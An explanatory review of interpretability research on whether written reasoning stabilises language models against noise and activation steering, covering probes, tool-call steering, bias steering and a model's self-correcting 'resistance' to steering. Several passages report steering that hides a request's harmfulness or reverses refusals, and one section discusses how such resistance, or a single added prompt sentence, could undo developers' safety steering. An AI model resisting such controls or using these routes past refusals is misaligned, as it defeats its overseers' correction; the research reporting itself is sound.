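*Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026) presents a method between the two kinds of reasoning, in which the model reasons mostly in latent tokens but writes out selected words. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, this method withstood noise on GSM8K clearly better than COCONUT did. In a Qwen model trained the same way, numbers made up a much larger share of the written tokens than in ordinary reasoning text. Writing down only a few intermediate results may therefore provide some protection,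 although differences in training between the two methods could account for part of the gap.

*Do Latent Tokens Think?* seems to find the opposite. The researchers disturbed either the written reasoning tokens or the latent tokens in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They looked for the smallest push that would make a probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states, stop detecting a concept. In one test they tried to hide a request's harmfulness so that the model would comply. In another they tried to give the model a cheerful personality. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged that the output had the intended quality. In the harmful-request test, this never happened before the push.

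| Model | Harmful requests, written | Harmful requests, latent | Cheerfulness before and after, written | Cheerfulness before and after, latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 50% | 5% | 26% → 100% | 3% → 4% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 58% | 0% | 31% → 47% | 22% → 18% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12% | 10% | 8% → 94% | 8% → 10% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 12% | 0% | 22% → 75% | 8% → 6% |

Disturbing latent tokens had almost no effect, probably because the models hardly used them. In the swap between questions mentioned earlier, LLaMA 3's accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed at 61% with latent tokens but fell from 63% to 43% with written reasoning. The other three models showed the same pattern. Each answer also had only five latent tokens, so the researchers had few to disturb.

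The result still matters for anchoring because it shows that written reasoning can be a good place to attack. The text shapes the answer, so a push that affects the model while it is writing can have a large effect on the answer. These pushes were directed, unlike the random noise that written reasoning withstood.

*Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the idea that words are necessary. In this method, a model reasons in continuous vectors and then writes a program. The researchers added so much noise that the vectors' directions were almost unrelated to the original ones (cosine similarity fell to 0.12, where 1 means the same direction). The share of programming problems solved fell only from 86.0% to 83.6%, within the margin of error, although the text of the programs changed a lot. The paper's explanation is that the vectors determine which solution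 the model writes, not whether it finds one. Alternatively, the model may barely need the vectors, as with COCONUT, or it may do most of its reasoning while writing the program.

### A model fed its own continuous output

Jones studied a method between feeding back words and feeding back raw hidden states. The model calculates probabilities for the next token as usual, and the software feeds back the average of all the token vectors, weighted by those probabilities, instead of picking one token. If the baker's model gives "48" a probability of 88% and "46" a probability of 12%, the next input is 88% of the vector for "48" plus 12% of the vector for "46". As the temperature falls towards zero, the average approaches the vector of the most likely token, and the method becomes greedy choice.

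For a small difference between two runs, Jones derives the factor by which it changes at each step:

D = (1/T) × Σ × J

T is the temperature, and J measures how much the network's final hidden state responds to a change in its input. Σ measures how widely the competing tokens' vectors are spread, given their probabilities. D, Σ and J are matrices, because the change can differ by direction. (In models that use different vectors for reading and writing tokens, Σ takes a slightly different form.)

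With only two candidate tokens, Σ is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the first. If "48" scores 2 points higher than "46", p(1 − p)/T is 0.059 at a temperature of 4, 0.105 at 1, 0.035 at 0.5 and 0.001 at 0.25. The average hardly responds to small changes in the scores at high temperatures, nor at low temperatures, where one token takes almost all the probability. This is a smooth form of the threshold effect. The exception is an exact tie, where p stays at 0.5 and p(1 − p)/T grows as the temperature falls.

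In between, the loop can become chaotic. In one of Jones's scans, small differences in the chaotic cases typically grew at a rate of 0.3 per step. At that rate, a rounding error of one part in 10^16 reaches 1% after about 107 steps. Jones found chaos in all three main model families in the study and in models with more than 70 billion parameters. Many other settings made the model repeat a short phrase forever. When Jones changed only the batch layout in the smallest model, the text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops and 7 of 192 repeating ones.

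Those loops used high-precision numbers, a fixed prompt and a single fed-back vector at a time. Chaos in them doesn't imply chaos in ordinary reasoning, where the context grows. Jones also tested a published method called Soft Thinking, which feeds back similar averages while the context grows. On 256 GSM8K problems, changing the batch size altered 21% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers with Soft Thinking and 2.3% with ordinary greedy reasoning.

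This is weaker evidence that words stabilise reasoning than it first appears, because when Jones fed back only the most probable token instead of the average, 17.6% of the answers still changed, which is not clearly better than 21%. Competence may matter more, since the model solved 89% of the problems with ordinary reasoning and only 22% to 30% with Soft Thinking. In the three reasoning models, which solved most of the problems either way, 14% to 29% of the answers changed with Soft Thinking, not much more than the 10% to 22% that changed with reasoning in words.

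Jones also ran a version similar to the fixed-text condition described earlier. Both batches received the same averages, recorded in a separate run, so rounding errors could no longer alter what the model fed back to itself. The share of changed answers fell from 21% to 6%. Most of the instability had therefore come from changes in the fed-back content, and fixing that content stabilised the answers even though it consisted of vectors rather than words.

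## Steering the answer before and during reasoning

Random noise rarely pushes a model toward one particular answer, so it can't show whether written text weakens steering. Directed pushes can, but experiments with them seem to disagree. Steering along a single direction flipped more than half of a reasoning model's decisions in some experiments, while in others the effect was a few percentage points or close to zero. Differences in the models, tasks and steered positions account for some of the disagreement.

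### Answers that a probe can read in advance

Steering a model toward an answer requires a direction for that answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* found such directions in the hidden states of five ordinary models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, before they began reasoning. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from given premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

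The researchers recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the reasoning began. They averaged the states that preceded a yes, subtracted the average of those that preceded a no, and used the resulting direction as a probe. The more closely a new hidden state aligns with this direction, the more likely the model is to finally answer yes. The researchers also randomized which answer was option A and which was option B, so the probe couldn't work by predicting a letter.

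They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random yes question above a random no question. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The probes scored above 0.98 for every model on anachronisms and social questions, between 0.81 and 0.96 on sport, and between 0.69 and 0.88 on logic. They attribute the low scores on logic to the models working out those answers as they write, which leaves less for the probes to detect beforehand.

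That can't be the whole explanation. Gemma 2 9B gained more from reasoning on the logic questions than any other model, going from 65% to 90% correct, yet its answers to them were also the easiest for a probe to predict in advance. A probe can apparently detect something that predicts the final answer before the model can give that answer.

An answer can also be readable early and still be open to change. The models barely needed reasoning text for questions about anachronisms, changing only 2% to 14% of their correct answers when the researchers replaced it with dots. But they changed 52% to 78% when the researchers inserted reasoning that implied the wrong answer without stating it.

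### Pushing toward the opposite answer

To test whether the probe's direction influences the answer, the researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly and steered the model toward the opposite answer. Steering the single layer where the probe worked best, at every token after the prompt, often flipped the answer.

A model that can no longer reason will guess, and guessing flips half of all yes-or-no answers, so the researchers also tried pushes of the same length in random directions at right angles to the probe's direction. Flip rates for these random pushes generally levelled off around 50%. The advantage of the probe's direction may be even larger than measured, because the researchers tested the random pushes partly on questions that the model had got wrong, where its answers were probably less stable.

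GPT-5-mini then sorted the reasoning behind the flipped answers. In some cases, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow, which the paper calls non-entailment. For example, one steered model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand and then rejected the statement that they were. In other cases, the model invented a premise that seemed to justify the wrong answer, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. The paper calls this confabulation.

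In a random sample of 200 texts, GPT-5-mini found 40 with only an unsupported conclusion, 47 with only false premises and 108 with both faults. It labelled the other five as sound, but this must be a mistake because all the answers were wrong. Texts with both faults became more common as the steering got stronger, so part of the effect was probably a general breakdown in reasoning.

When the conclusion doesn't follow from the reasoning, the text still supports the original answer but didn't stop the model from changing it. When the model invents a premise, the steering has altered the reasoning itself, and the text now supports the new answer. However, the steering was still active when the model wrote its final answer, so an unsupported conclusion could come from steering the answer token alone, after the model had reasoned normally. Switching off the steering just before the answer would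 separate these possibilities, but the researchers left that for later work.

The researchers repeated the experiment on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. The probe read its answers well only on anachronisms, and even there steering flipped hardly any more answers than random pushes did. They speculate that a reasoning model's answer depends less on what it decided in advance and more on the text it writes, which would be anchoring. But the technique may also have worked poorly because GPT-OSS 20B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. *Therefore I am. I Think* left it out of its own steering tests because such models need a different method.

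### Decisions to call a tool

The two reasoning models that *Therefore I am. I Think* steered, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, were often easy to redirect. They had to decide whether to call a tool in response to questions from two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. Calling a tool means writing a request to run software such as a weather lookup. Sometimes the right choice is not to call one, for instance because none of the available tools fits the question.

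Probes predicted the models' decisions before any reasoning was written, with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. The probes did worse about 5% of the way into the reasoning and were almost perfect by the end. The early and late predictions agreed more than 80% of the time.

The steering direction was again the difference between two averages, here the average hidden state before decisions to call a tool and the average before decisions not to. The researchers steered both while the model processed the prompt and while it wrote. This changed the attention cache for the question, so if the model attended to the question again, it would have used the altered entries.

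The table shows the results at the highest steering strength, with 100 test cases per row. Token counts are average reasoning lengths before and after steering.

| Model and benchmark | Push | Flipped, with reasoning | Flipped, without reasoning | Tokens in flipped cases | Tokens in resisted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | Toward a call | 62% | 29% | 420 → 735 | 158 → 156 |
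| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | Away from a call | 49% | 18% | 537 → 741 | 208 → 477 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | Toward a call | 53% | 27% | 431 → 598 | 307 → 305 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | Away from a call | 26% | 20% | 442 → 791 | 266 → 474 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | Toward a call | 21% | – | 542 → 568 | 261 → 365 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | Away from a call | 11% | – | 1,062 → 1,606 | 678 → 645 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | Toward a call | 79% | – | 716 → 959 | 709 → 819 |
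| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | Away from a call | 58% | – | 623 → 1,262 | 259 → 565 |

Steering flipped fewer of Qwen3-4B's decisions in all four rows when the model answered without reasoning. If any reasoning text made a model harder to steer, we'd expect the opposite. But the researchers were steering the model while it wrote its reasoning, which gave the steering hundreds more tokens to act on. Reasoning written without steering might still have made the decision harder to flip.

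Longer reasoning didn't seem to help models resist steering either. In every row, the model had written more before steering in the cases that flipped than in those that didn't, although the difference is tiny for GLM-Z1-9B when steered toward a call on BFCL. Models probably write more when a request is unclear, and those decisions should be easier to change.

Two other models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified how the reasoning had changed. They agreed on 161 of the decisions that flipped toward a tool call, and in 156 of them the steered model had invented support for the call or dismissed a reason against it. In one example, a user asked to hear "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play music when it wasn't steered, but set the volume to 100 when it was.

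Steering the model away from a tool call mostly made it hesitate. Of the 88 flips on which the judges agreed, 61 involved extra hedging or wavering between the two choices. When a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the steered model got stuck on whether the city's name needed a state and asked for more details. The contrast with steering toward a call may be due more to the nature of tool calls than to steering. To make a call, the model has to find or make up specific inputs, whereas any doubt is enough to justify not calling.

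Many decisions stayed the same despite steering. In about two thirds of the resisted cases on which the judges agreed, they saw no meaningful change in the reasoning, and most of the others contained extra hedging. When asked about the weather in the Mexican state of Quintana Roo, the steered model wrote 3.6 times as much as before, mostly about whether the tool accepted states, and then made the same call. The probe's estimate of the chance of a call was already 100% before the reasoning began, so the decision may have been secure from the start. But a high reading doesn't guarantee that a decision will hold, since the one on the salon request flipped after a reading of 99.9%.

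As a control, the researchers steered with a direction for true versus false statements, taken from a set of logic problems with hidden states of similar size. This flipped no decisions in either model on either benchmark, so the flips in the main experiment depended on what the direction represented.

With GLM-Z1-9B, the result also depended heavily on the task, so we can't call the model hard or easy to steer in general. On When2Call, tripling the steering strength barely changed the share of calls the researchers could suppress (10%, then 9%, then 11%). On BFCL, the same kind of steering suppressed 58%. The researchers used larger multiples on BFCL because the model's hidden states were much larger there, so the strengths aren't directly comparable.

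### One bias, two related models

Liu and Sreedhar made a more controlled comparison in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, using two models with the same architecture, only one of them trained to reason. They used questions designed to trigger well-known errors of judgement, such as the conjunction fallacy, which means rating two things together as more likely than one of them alone. The lure rate is the share of answers that make the tempting error.

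Liu and Sreedhar tested steering on the three types of question where the models most often gave the lure answer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model, the lure rate rose steadily from 31% to 69% as the steering coefficient α went from +5 to −5, a range of 37.5 points before rounding. None of the output was incoherent. In its reasoning counterpart, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the range was only 5 points, with no stable trend. Trying four different layers didn't strengthen the effect, even though one of them was the layer where a probe detected the bias most accurately.

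Liu and Sreedhar conclude only that one fixed direction at one scale can control the ordinary model but fail to control the reasoning model. They don't rule out that the reasoning model would respond to better-calibrated steering, to steering that changes as the reasoning proceeds, or to steering across more layers. They also saw no effect when they steered only around the final answer. But that steering may have been too weak, since a related check on the prompt found almost no change in the model's predictions.

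A strong push could also have had little effect because the reasoning model was more certain of each answer. Suppose an ordinary model is undecided on every question and makes the tempting error 50% of the time, a lure rate of 50%. A push that multiplies the odds of the error by 2.2 raises the lure rate to 69%, and an equal push the other way lowers it to 31%. Now suppose a reasoning model also has a lure rate of 50%, but is 98% likely to make the error on half the questions and 2% likely on the other half. The same two pushes change its lure rate to only 51.7% and 48.3%, a range of about 3 points instead of 38.

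The second model may be so certain because of its reasoning text, which would be anchoring. But training could also have taught it to recognise some of the traps at once, and it would then be just as certain without any text. Training may also have changed which directions control the answer, or how large the hidden states are relative to the push. Separating these explanations requires testing a single model with the three versions of the text described earlier, because a comparison between two models can't distinguish them.

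In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) steered the same R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Steering reversed refusals in 39% of cases when the reasoning was kept fixed, 70% when it was removed and 94% when the model rewrote it under steering. So this model can be steered, at least on refusals. The drop from 70% to 39% is also the strongest evidence for anchoring so far, because the model is the same and only the text differs. The 94% fits the tool-call results, where Qwen3-4B was easier to steer when it wrote its reasoning under the disturbance than when it wrote none.

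### When the answer settles

Timing might explain the rest of the conflict. Steering could work while a model is still undecided and fail once its preference has settled. To test this, researchers need a way to tell when a model's preference settles.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured it without a trained probe. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct simple arithmetic questions and had it write several lines before its verdict. At each token, they calculated

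δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

Here P(yes) is the probability that the model would continue with wording that means yes, and P(no) is the corresponding probability for no. They counted a preference as settled from the first token where it matched the eventual verdict with |δ| of at least 2, as long as it didn't switch before the verdict. A δ of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88%, the same as for "48" in the baker's example.

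When the model was asked whether the sum of four numbers is even, its preference settled 17 to 20 tokens before the verdict became visible, depending on the wording, which was about 60% of the way through the text. When it was asked whether one sum is larger than another, its preference settled about 31 tokens before, close to the beginning. The model also settled on wrong answers, so δ tracks the answer the model will write, whether or not it is correct.

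These numbers come from fixed templates and greedy choice, and a stricter answer format shortened the gap before the verdict. In a small steering trial, Zhang and colleagues could shift δ a little, but they rarely reversed the preference and couldn't reliably change the verdict. Settled preferences may resist steering, or the steering may have been too weak. Their definition also covers only undisturbed runs, so a preference that counts as settled might still change when the model is disturbed.

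On longer and more varied reasoning, the timing depends heavily on difficulty. *Reasoning Theater*, from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, covers DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B. Both are much larger than the models in most of these experiments. The researchers estimated each model's answer partway through its reasoning in three ways: training a probe, forcing the model to answer immediately, and having another language model guess the answer from the text so far.

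On the easier questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that relies heavily on recall, the probe and the forced answers were well above chance from the start, while the model that read only the text lagged behind. On GPQA-Diamond, whose harder questions need several steps, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95% cut its token use by 68% on MMLU and 33% on GPQA-Diamond, with little or no loss of accuracy.

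If a model already has its answer before it writes any reasoning, the text can't be the source of that answer and may do little to stabilise it. Anchoring should be easier to find on questions where the model works out its answer as it writes. The yes-or-no experiment is a poor test for anchoring because it mostly used questions where the model had its answer before writing.

The timing explanation fits part of the evidence. The models normally reasoned for longer on the tool-call decisions that flipped, which suggests that those decisions took longer to settle. But timing doesn't explain the results on anachronisms. Probes could predict the answers in both the ordinary models and GPT-OSS 20B, yet steering clearly beat random pushes in most of the ordinary models and hardly beat them in GPT-OSS 20B.

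The early reading may also be a first guess that the model can still abandon. Dang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The First Impression Problem*, report that reasoning models form a guess as soon as they see a question, often without writing it down. They identify this guess as a key trigger of overthinking (redundant reasoning steps) when it conflicts with the reasoning that follows. Steering the first guess might therefore lengthen the reasoning without changing the answer, as in the Quintana Roo case.

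Another possibility is that the direction stops working as the text grows. Zhang and colleagues could predict δ from hidden states with a correlation of about 0.95 when they trained and tested on the same prompt wording, but only about 0.4 when they tested on a new wording. Liu and Sreedhar found that a linear boundary separates biased from unbiased cases better at some points in the reasoning than at others. A direction taken from the end of the prompt may be irrelevant 500 tokens later, and the effect of steering would then fade even if the reasoning text did nothing to stabilise the answer.

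A model may not represent some answers as a single direction in its activations, so steering methods that add the same vector at every token might have little effect on them. In Goodfire's experiments, simple probes that read one token at a time reached at most 32% accuracy on four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%. The successful probes combined information from many tokens.

The direct test would be to apply the same steering for the same number of tokens, once before the preference settles and once after. The yes-or-no, tool-call and main bias experiments all steered continuously, so they didn't test this. The test should be feasible because probes can track a preference as the model writes. Goodfire also cites a 2025 paper by Zur and colleagues, *Are Language Models Aware of the Road Not Taken?*, as showing that information about uncertainty during reasoning can be read from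 hidden states. The test would also need to be run with the text fixed, because late steering has less text left to change, and that alone could weaken its effect.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better text prediction in the base model and some architectural changes improve reasoning without written steps. The answer may therefore settle earlier in newer models, and anchoring, which depends on written text, would then have less influence on it.

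## A model that returns to the question while still being steered

Steering can also push a model toward a subject unrelated to the question. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five ordinary models this way while the models answered practical questions. The largest, Llama-3.3-70B, sometimes drifted off topic, wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question, even though the steering continued at every token. The researchers call this endogenous steering resistance because the recovery comes from the model itself.

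The models answered without separate reasoning text. But an answer of several paragraphs feeds back into the model just as reasoning does, so these experiments can still help show whether text the model has already written weakens steering.

### Boosting an unrelated concept

The 38 questions asked for explanations of common tasks, such as adding fractions, changing a bike tyre or folding a fitted sheet. The steering directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that learns to break each hidden state down into a few active items from a very long list. Each item is called a latent (unrelated to COCONUT's latent tokens) and has a direction that researchers can add to hidden states. Many latents correspond to a recognisable concept, such as cooking terms.

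For each response, the researchers picked a latent at random and added its direction to the hidden states of one layer at every token the model wrote. They excluded the 100 latents that were most active when the model answered the same question normally. They also excluded latents with abstract labels, because a sudden change of topic, such as to Hawaiian tourism, is easier to detect than a change of tone. They set the strength for each latent so that the model's first attempts would score about 30 out of 100. Unsteered answers averaged between 88 and 92.

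Another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, judged the responses. It split each response wherever the steered model openly started over, then scored each attempt on how well it answered the question and avoided the boosted concept. A response counted as resistance if its last attempt scored higher than its first.

On their project page, McKenzie and colleagues describe asking Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while boosting a latent for lists of body positions. The model told the user to stand with feet together, lean forward and count the "zaps" in their body to find the probability. After starting a similar passage about sitting, it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", apologised for the confusion and explained how to count possible outcomes. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75, though the second still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, a law of optics.

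### Rare recovery in a narrow range

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and in 3.8% it restarted and improved. In the four smaller models (2 to 27 billion parameters), fewer than 1% of responses did so. None of the 7,892 unsteered responses contained a restart, so the steering must have caused them. The choice of sparse autoencoders doesn't seem to matter, because Llama-3.3-70B still restarted and improved in 3.6% of 278 responses when the researchers steered it with directions taken from random Wikipedia articles instead.

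About half of the restarts therefore led to a higher score, but the last attempt would beat the first almost half the time by chance even if later attempts were no better on average. The model also probably restarts mostly after bad attempts, which are easy to beat. The success rate alone can't show that a restart protects the rest of the answer from steering.

Recovery also depends on the steering strength. If the steering is too weak, the model has nothing to recover from, and if it is too strong, the output breaks down into repetition. The researchers tried ten strengths, ranging from three standard deviations below to three above the level at which first attempts scored 30. Successful restarts were most common slightly below that level, at 1.0% of responses. This is lower than 3.8% because the test used the same strength for every latent, which was too strong for some and too weak for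 others. With about 226 responses at each strength, 1.0% is only two responses, so the position of the peak is uncertain.

These figures all leave out silent recovery, because the judge counts only one attempt when a model drifts back to the question without announcing it. McKenzie and colleagues tried to measure silent recovery with a different judge prompt, but the prompt failed a blind check. Responses that the judge rated 8 or higher out of 10 for recovery got an average of 3.3 from a human, partly because some had never gone off topic. The smaller models may therefore recover more often than the figures suggest. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that later layers may also correct steered hidden states without leaving a sign in the text.

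### Off-topic text without the steering

A model might restart because its hidden states carry some sign of the disturbance itself, or because it reacts to the off-topic words it has already written. To separate these causes, McKenzie and colleagues took the beginnings of steered, off-topic responses and used them as prefill for Llama-3.3-70B in a new run without steering. If restarts depended on the disturbance, they should have disappeared in this run.

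| Condition | Runs | Restarted | Restarts that improved the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, after 500 characters of off-topic text | 200 | 7.0% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, after 1,100 characters | 192 | 13.5% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, after 1,500 characters | 177 | 11.3% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, after 2,000 characters | 109 | 11.9% | about 95% |
| Steered throughout, no prefill | – | 2–3% | about 50% |

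Restarts became more common, so the off-topic text is enough to trigger them. The steering seems both to make restarts rarer and to spoil about half of the attempts that follow.

The comparison is rough, though. The steered runs used only the questions that had produced long off-topic responses, which excludes many cases where the model corrected itself early. This is why their restart rate is 2–3% rather than 7.4%. The researchers also didn't keep separate counts for the steered runs that correspond to each prefill length. The 95% figure is based on only about 73 restarts across the four lengths.

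Even with steering off, the model failed to restart in 86% to 93% of runs. If it kept writing about body positions, this would support the claim that a model continues whatever is in its text, right or wrong. But it may often have returned to the question without saying so, and the judge would have missed these recoveries from corrupted text.

### On-topic text with the steering

After a restart, the recent text is about the question again, which might be enough to keep the model on topic under steering. That would amount to anchoring. McKenzie and colleagues tested this on 447 episodes of resistance from Llama-3.3-70B. For each one, they compared the model's text after its restart with two other steered continuations, one with no earlier text to continue from and one that continued from an on-topic passage of the same length as the post-restart text, taken from an unsteered run. A judge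 scored how relevant each continuation was to the question, on a scale that isn't comparable with the earlier scores.

| Condition, all under steering | Average relevance |
|---|---|
| No earlier text | 8.7 |
| Continuing from ordinary on-topic text | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after a restart | 54.5 |

Compared with no text, ordinary on-topic text raised the score by about 22 points, and the model's own corrective text raised it by about 46. Ordinary text therefore explains just under half of the improvement, and about 24 points remain unexplained.

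The 22-point difference is good evidence that written text weakens steering, because only the text differs between the two conditions, as in the comparison of removed and fixed reasoning in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The main weakness is that the design doesn't control for length, so a passage of unrelated text might also have raised the score. Another limitation is that the test measured whether the model stayed on topic, which is easier than getting the answer right.

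The other 24 points are harder to interpret. McKenzie and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The corrective text may guide the model more strongly than ordinary text does, perhaps because it explicitly rejects what came before. Restarting may activate other internal processes. Or the model may use the disturbance as information about which direction to suppress.

The gap could also come from how the researchers chose the episodes. They counted a restart as resistance only if the last attempt scored higher than the first, so the 54.5 is an average over successful restarts only. They didn't filter the continuations from ordinary text this way. In the main experiment, about half of all restarts failed to improve the score. If the failed ones had a relevance of 8.7, the same as with no text, the average over all restarts would be about 32, close to the 30.4 for ordinary text. The real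 average may be higher, since a failed restart can still be partly on topic. Until someone measures the relevance of the failed restarts, we can't tell whether corrective text works better than other on-topic text.

A better test would cut each corrective passage shortly after the restart, before it is clear whether the correction succeeds, and generate several steered continuations from there. The experimenter could then compare these with continuations from ordinary on-topic text of the same length.

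### Latents that contribute to restarts

McKenzie and colleagues also looked for parts of the model that help produce restarts. They shuffled Llama-3.3-70B's normal answers so that each followed the wrong question, then found 26 latents whose activity differed between the correct and shuffled pairs. When they set all 26 to zero during steering, restarts fell from 7.4% of responses to 5.5%, and successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%. First attempts scored about the same as before, so zeroing the latents didn't simply weaken the steering or damage the model's answers.

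Removing other latents didn't have this effect. When the researchers zeroed three random sets of 26 latents with similar activity, the rate of successful restarts was 4.2%, slightly above normal. The original 26 latents therefore contribute to restarts, but most restarts happen without them.

The 26 latents may not all be off-topic detectors, as the researchers originally called them. On average, they were 4.4 times as active during off-topic passages as in responses that never went off topic, but eight of them were more active on correct pairs than on shuffled ones. Removing only those eight seemed to reduce restarts as much as removing the other 18. The evidence for that result is thin because it comes from a follow-up on 20 new questions, with about 240 responses per condition. There were about 12 successful restarts with all latents intact, 8 without the 18, 7 without the eight and 9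 without any of the 26. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

### More restarts without better ones

McKenzie and colleagues got Llama-3.3-70B to restart more often by instructing it to stop and get back on track if it noticed that it was going off topic. Restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% of responses, and successful restarts rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. About half of restarts succeeded with or without the instruction, so the instruction didn't help the model resist the steering once it had restarted.

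Training had a similar effect. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write examples that start off topic, admit the mistake and then answer properly, and used them to train Llama-3.1-8B. They trained it only on the part from the admission onward, so that it wouldn't learn to go off topic. According to McKenzie and colleagues' project page, successful restarts rose from 0.4% to 18.3% of responses. The model restarted more often under steering when the training data contained more of these examples, but the share of restarts that succeeded stayed flat, so the increase came from more attempts.

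The model may have learned the phrases of self-correction without learning to correct itself. Or continued steering may limit how good any second attempt can be, however well the model has learned self-correction. The prefill control supports the second explanation, at least for the larger model, whose restarts almost always succeeded without steering. Training the small model while steering it might have taught it to write better second attempts despite the steering, but the researchers did not try this.

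Reasoning models often write phrases like "wait" in their reasoning text, and their training rewards correct final answers, so they may have learned restarts that lead to correct answers. Llama-3.3-70B had no such training, so its 3.8% is a poor estimate of how often a reasoning model would recover.

### Are larger models harder to steer?

Llama-3.3-70B resisted steering more than the smaller models did, which suggests that resistance grows with size, but McKenzie and colleagues can't separate size from architecture and training. They also steered the models at different depths, adding the direction 41% of the way through the layers of Llama-3.3-70B and 48% to 62% of the way through the others. They chose the earlier layer because it produced clearer results, and they suspect it did so by leaving more layers to process and perhaps correct the disturbance. The difference in depth may therefore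 explain part of the apparent effect of size.

Other experiments have measured directly how well steering works in models of different sizes. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered three models toward or away from refusing harmful requests and summarised the results with a curve:

y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

Here y is the largest effect that steering achieved and x is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives 0.21 for the model with 7 billion parameters, 0.09 for 13 billion and 0.08 for 70 billion. Nearly all of the decline occurs between the two smaller models. A curve with three adjustable numbers can fit most sets of three points that fall and level off, so it is weak evidence about other sizes. Ali and colleagues suspect that larger models "drown out" the steering with the additional computation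 that follows it, but they didn't test this.

In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) found that steering had the same peak effect in the newer Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The larger model needed and tolerated stronger steering. Positive steering had the intended effect up to a strength of about 2 in the smaller model and about 6 in the larger one.

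This might mean that the larger model resists steering better, or only that the same steering setting pushes it less. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered models toward concepts such as Paris and measured how much more likely related words became. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the same setting added a vector between 12% and 27% as long as the hidden state, with no clear relation to model size. Without correcting for this, larger models seemed easier to steer. The trend was no longer significant when they scaled each push to the hidden state and chose the layer and strength on a separate set of concepts, though a moderate increase with size is still possible. Steering also had a significant effect in all five of the larger models they tested, which had up to 72 billion parameters.

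The remaining evidence is mixed:

- Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, compared OLMo-2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 16 combinations of concept and steering method. They scored the output on whether it showed the concept, made sense and stayed varied. The smaller model did significantly better in eight combinations and the larger one in two.
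- In the Pythia family, the number of concepts that could be steered rose from 5 out of 23 at 160 million parameters to 9 at 6.9 billion, according to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), but growth levelled off after 2.8 billion.
- *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), which covers hundreds of concepts, reports that newer and larger models are easier to steer.
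- A 2026 forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, describes an attempt to make Gemma 3 models call a caracara, which is a falcon, an owl. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. Commenters objected that the steering method was very simple, and the author thinks that false facts may be unusually hard to steer toward.

Larger models can therefore be harder to steer in some setups, but there is no general rule. None of these comparisons varied the text the model had already written, so even a clear effect of size wouldn't show that anchoring gets stronger in larger models.

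### Helpful and harmful steering

Resistance would be useful if an attacker with access to a model's hidden states tried to steer the model away from its task. But developers and researchers also use steering for safety. AE Studio, where most of the researchers work, lists several such uses in its essay *Endogenous Steering Resistance*, including making models less aware of being tested and shaping their personality during training. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model cannot distinguish helpful from harmful steering, so resistance could block both.

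This concern is still hypothetical. The researchers steered only toward harmless distractions, and even Llama-3.3-70B restarted in fewer than 8% of responses. They haven't tested whether it resists steering toward or away from harmful content, or whether an attacker could avoid triggering a restart. The result with the added instruction is the most practical reason for concern. If it carries over to safety steering, a user could weaken a developer's steering by adding one sentence to the prompt.

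The prefill control suggests that this resistance has limits. If off-topic words trigger the restart, the model may not restart when steering keeps the text on topic. For example, steering toward a tool call produces reasoning about the user's request that looks relevant, even when the grounds for the call are invented. In that case, the resistance would protect a model against crude distractions but not against a subtle push toward a wrong answer. It would also leave subtle safety steering mostly intact.

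## Steering doubt and length while the answer mostly stays

Steering can also change how much a model doubts itself without pushing it toward another subject or answer. In two November 2026 papers that tested this in reasoning models, steering made the reasoning text much shorter or longer, but most answers stayed the same. This looks like anchoring, but the models may have already solved the problems and been rechecking them.

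### One answer, proposed many times

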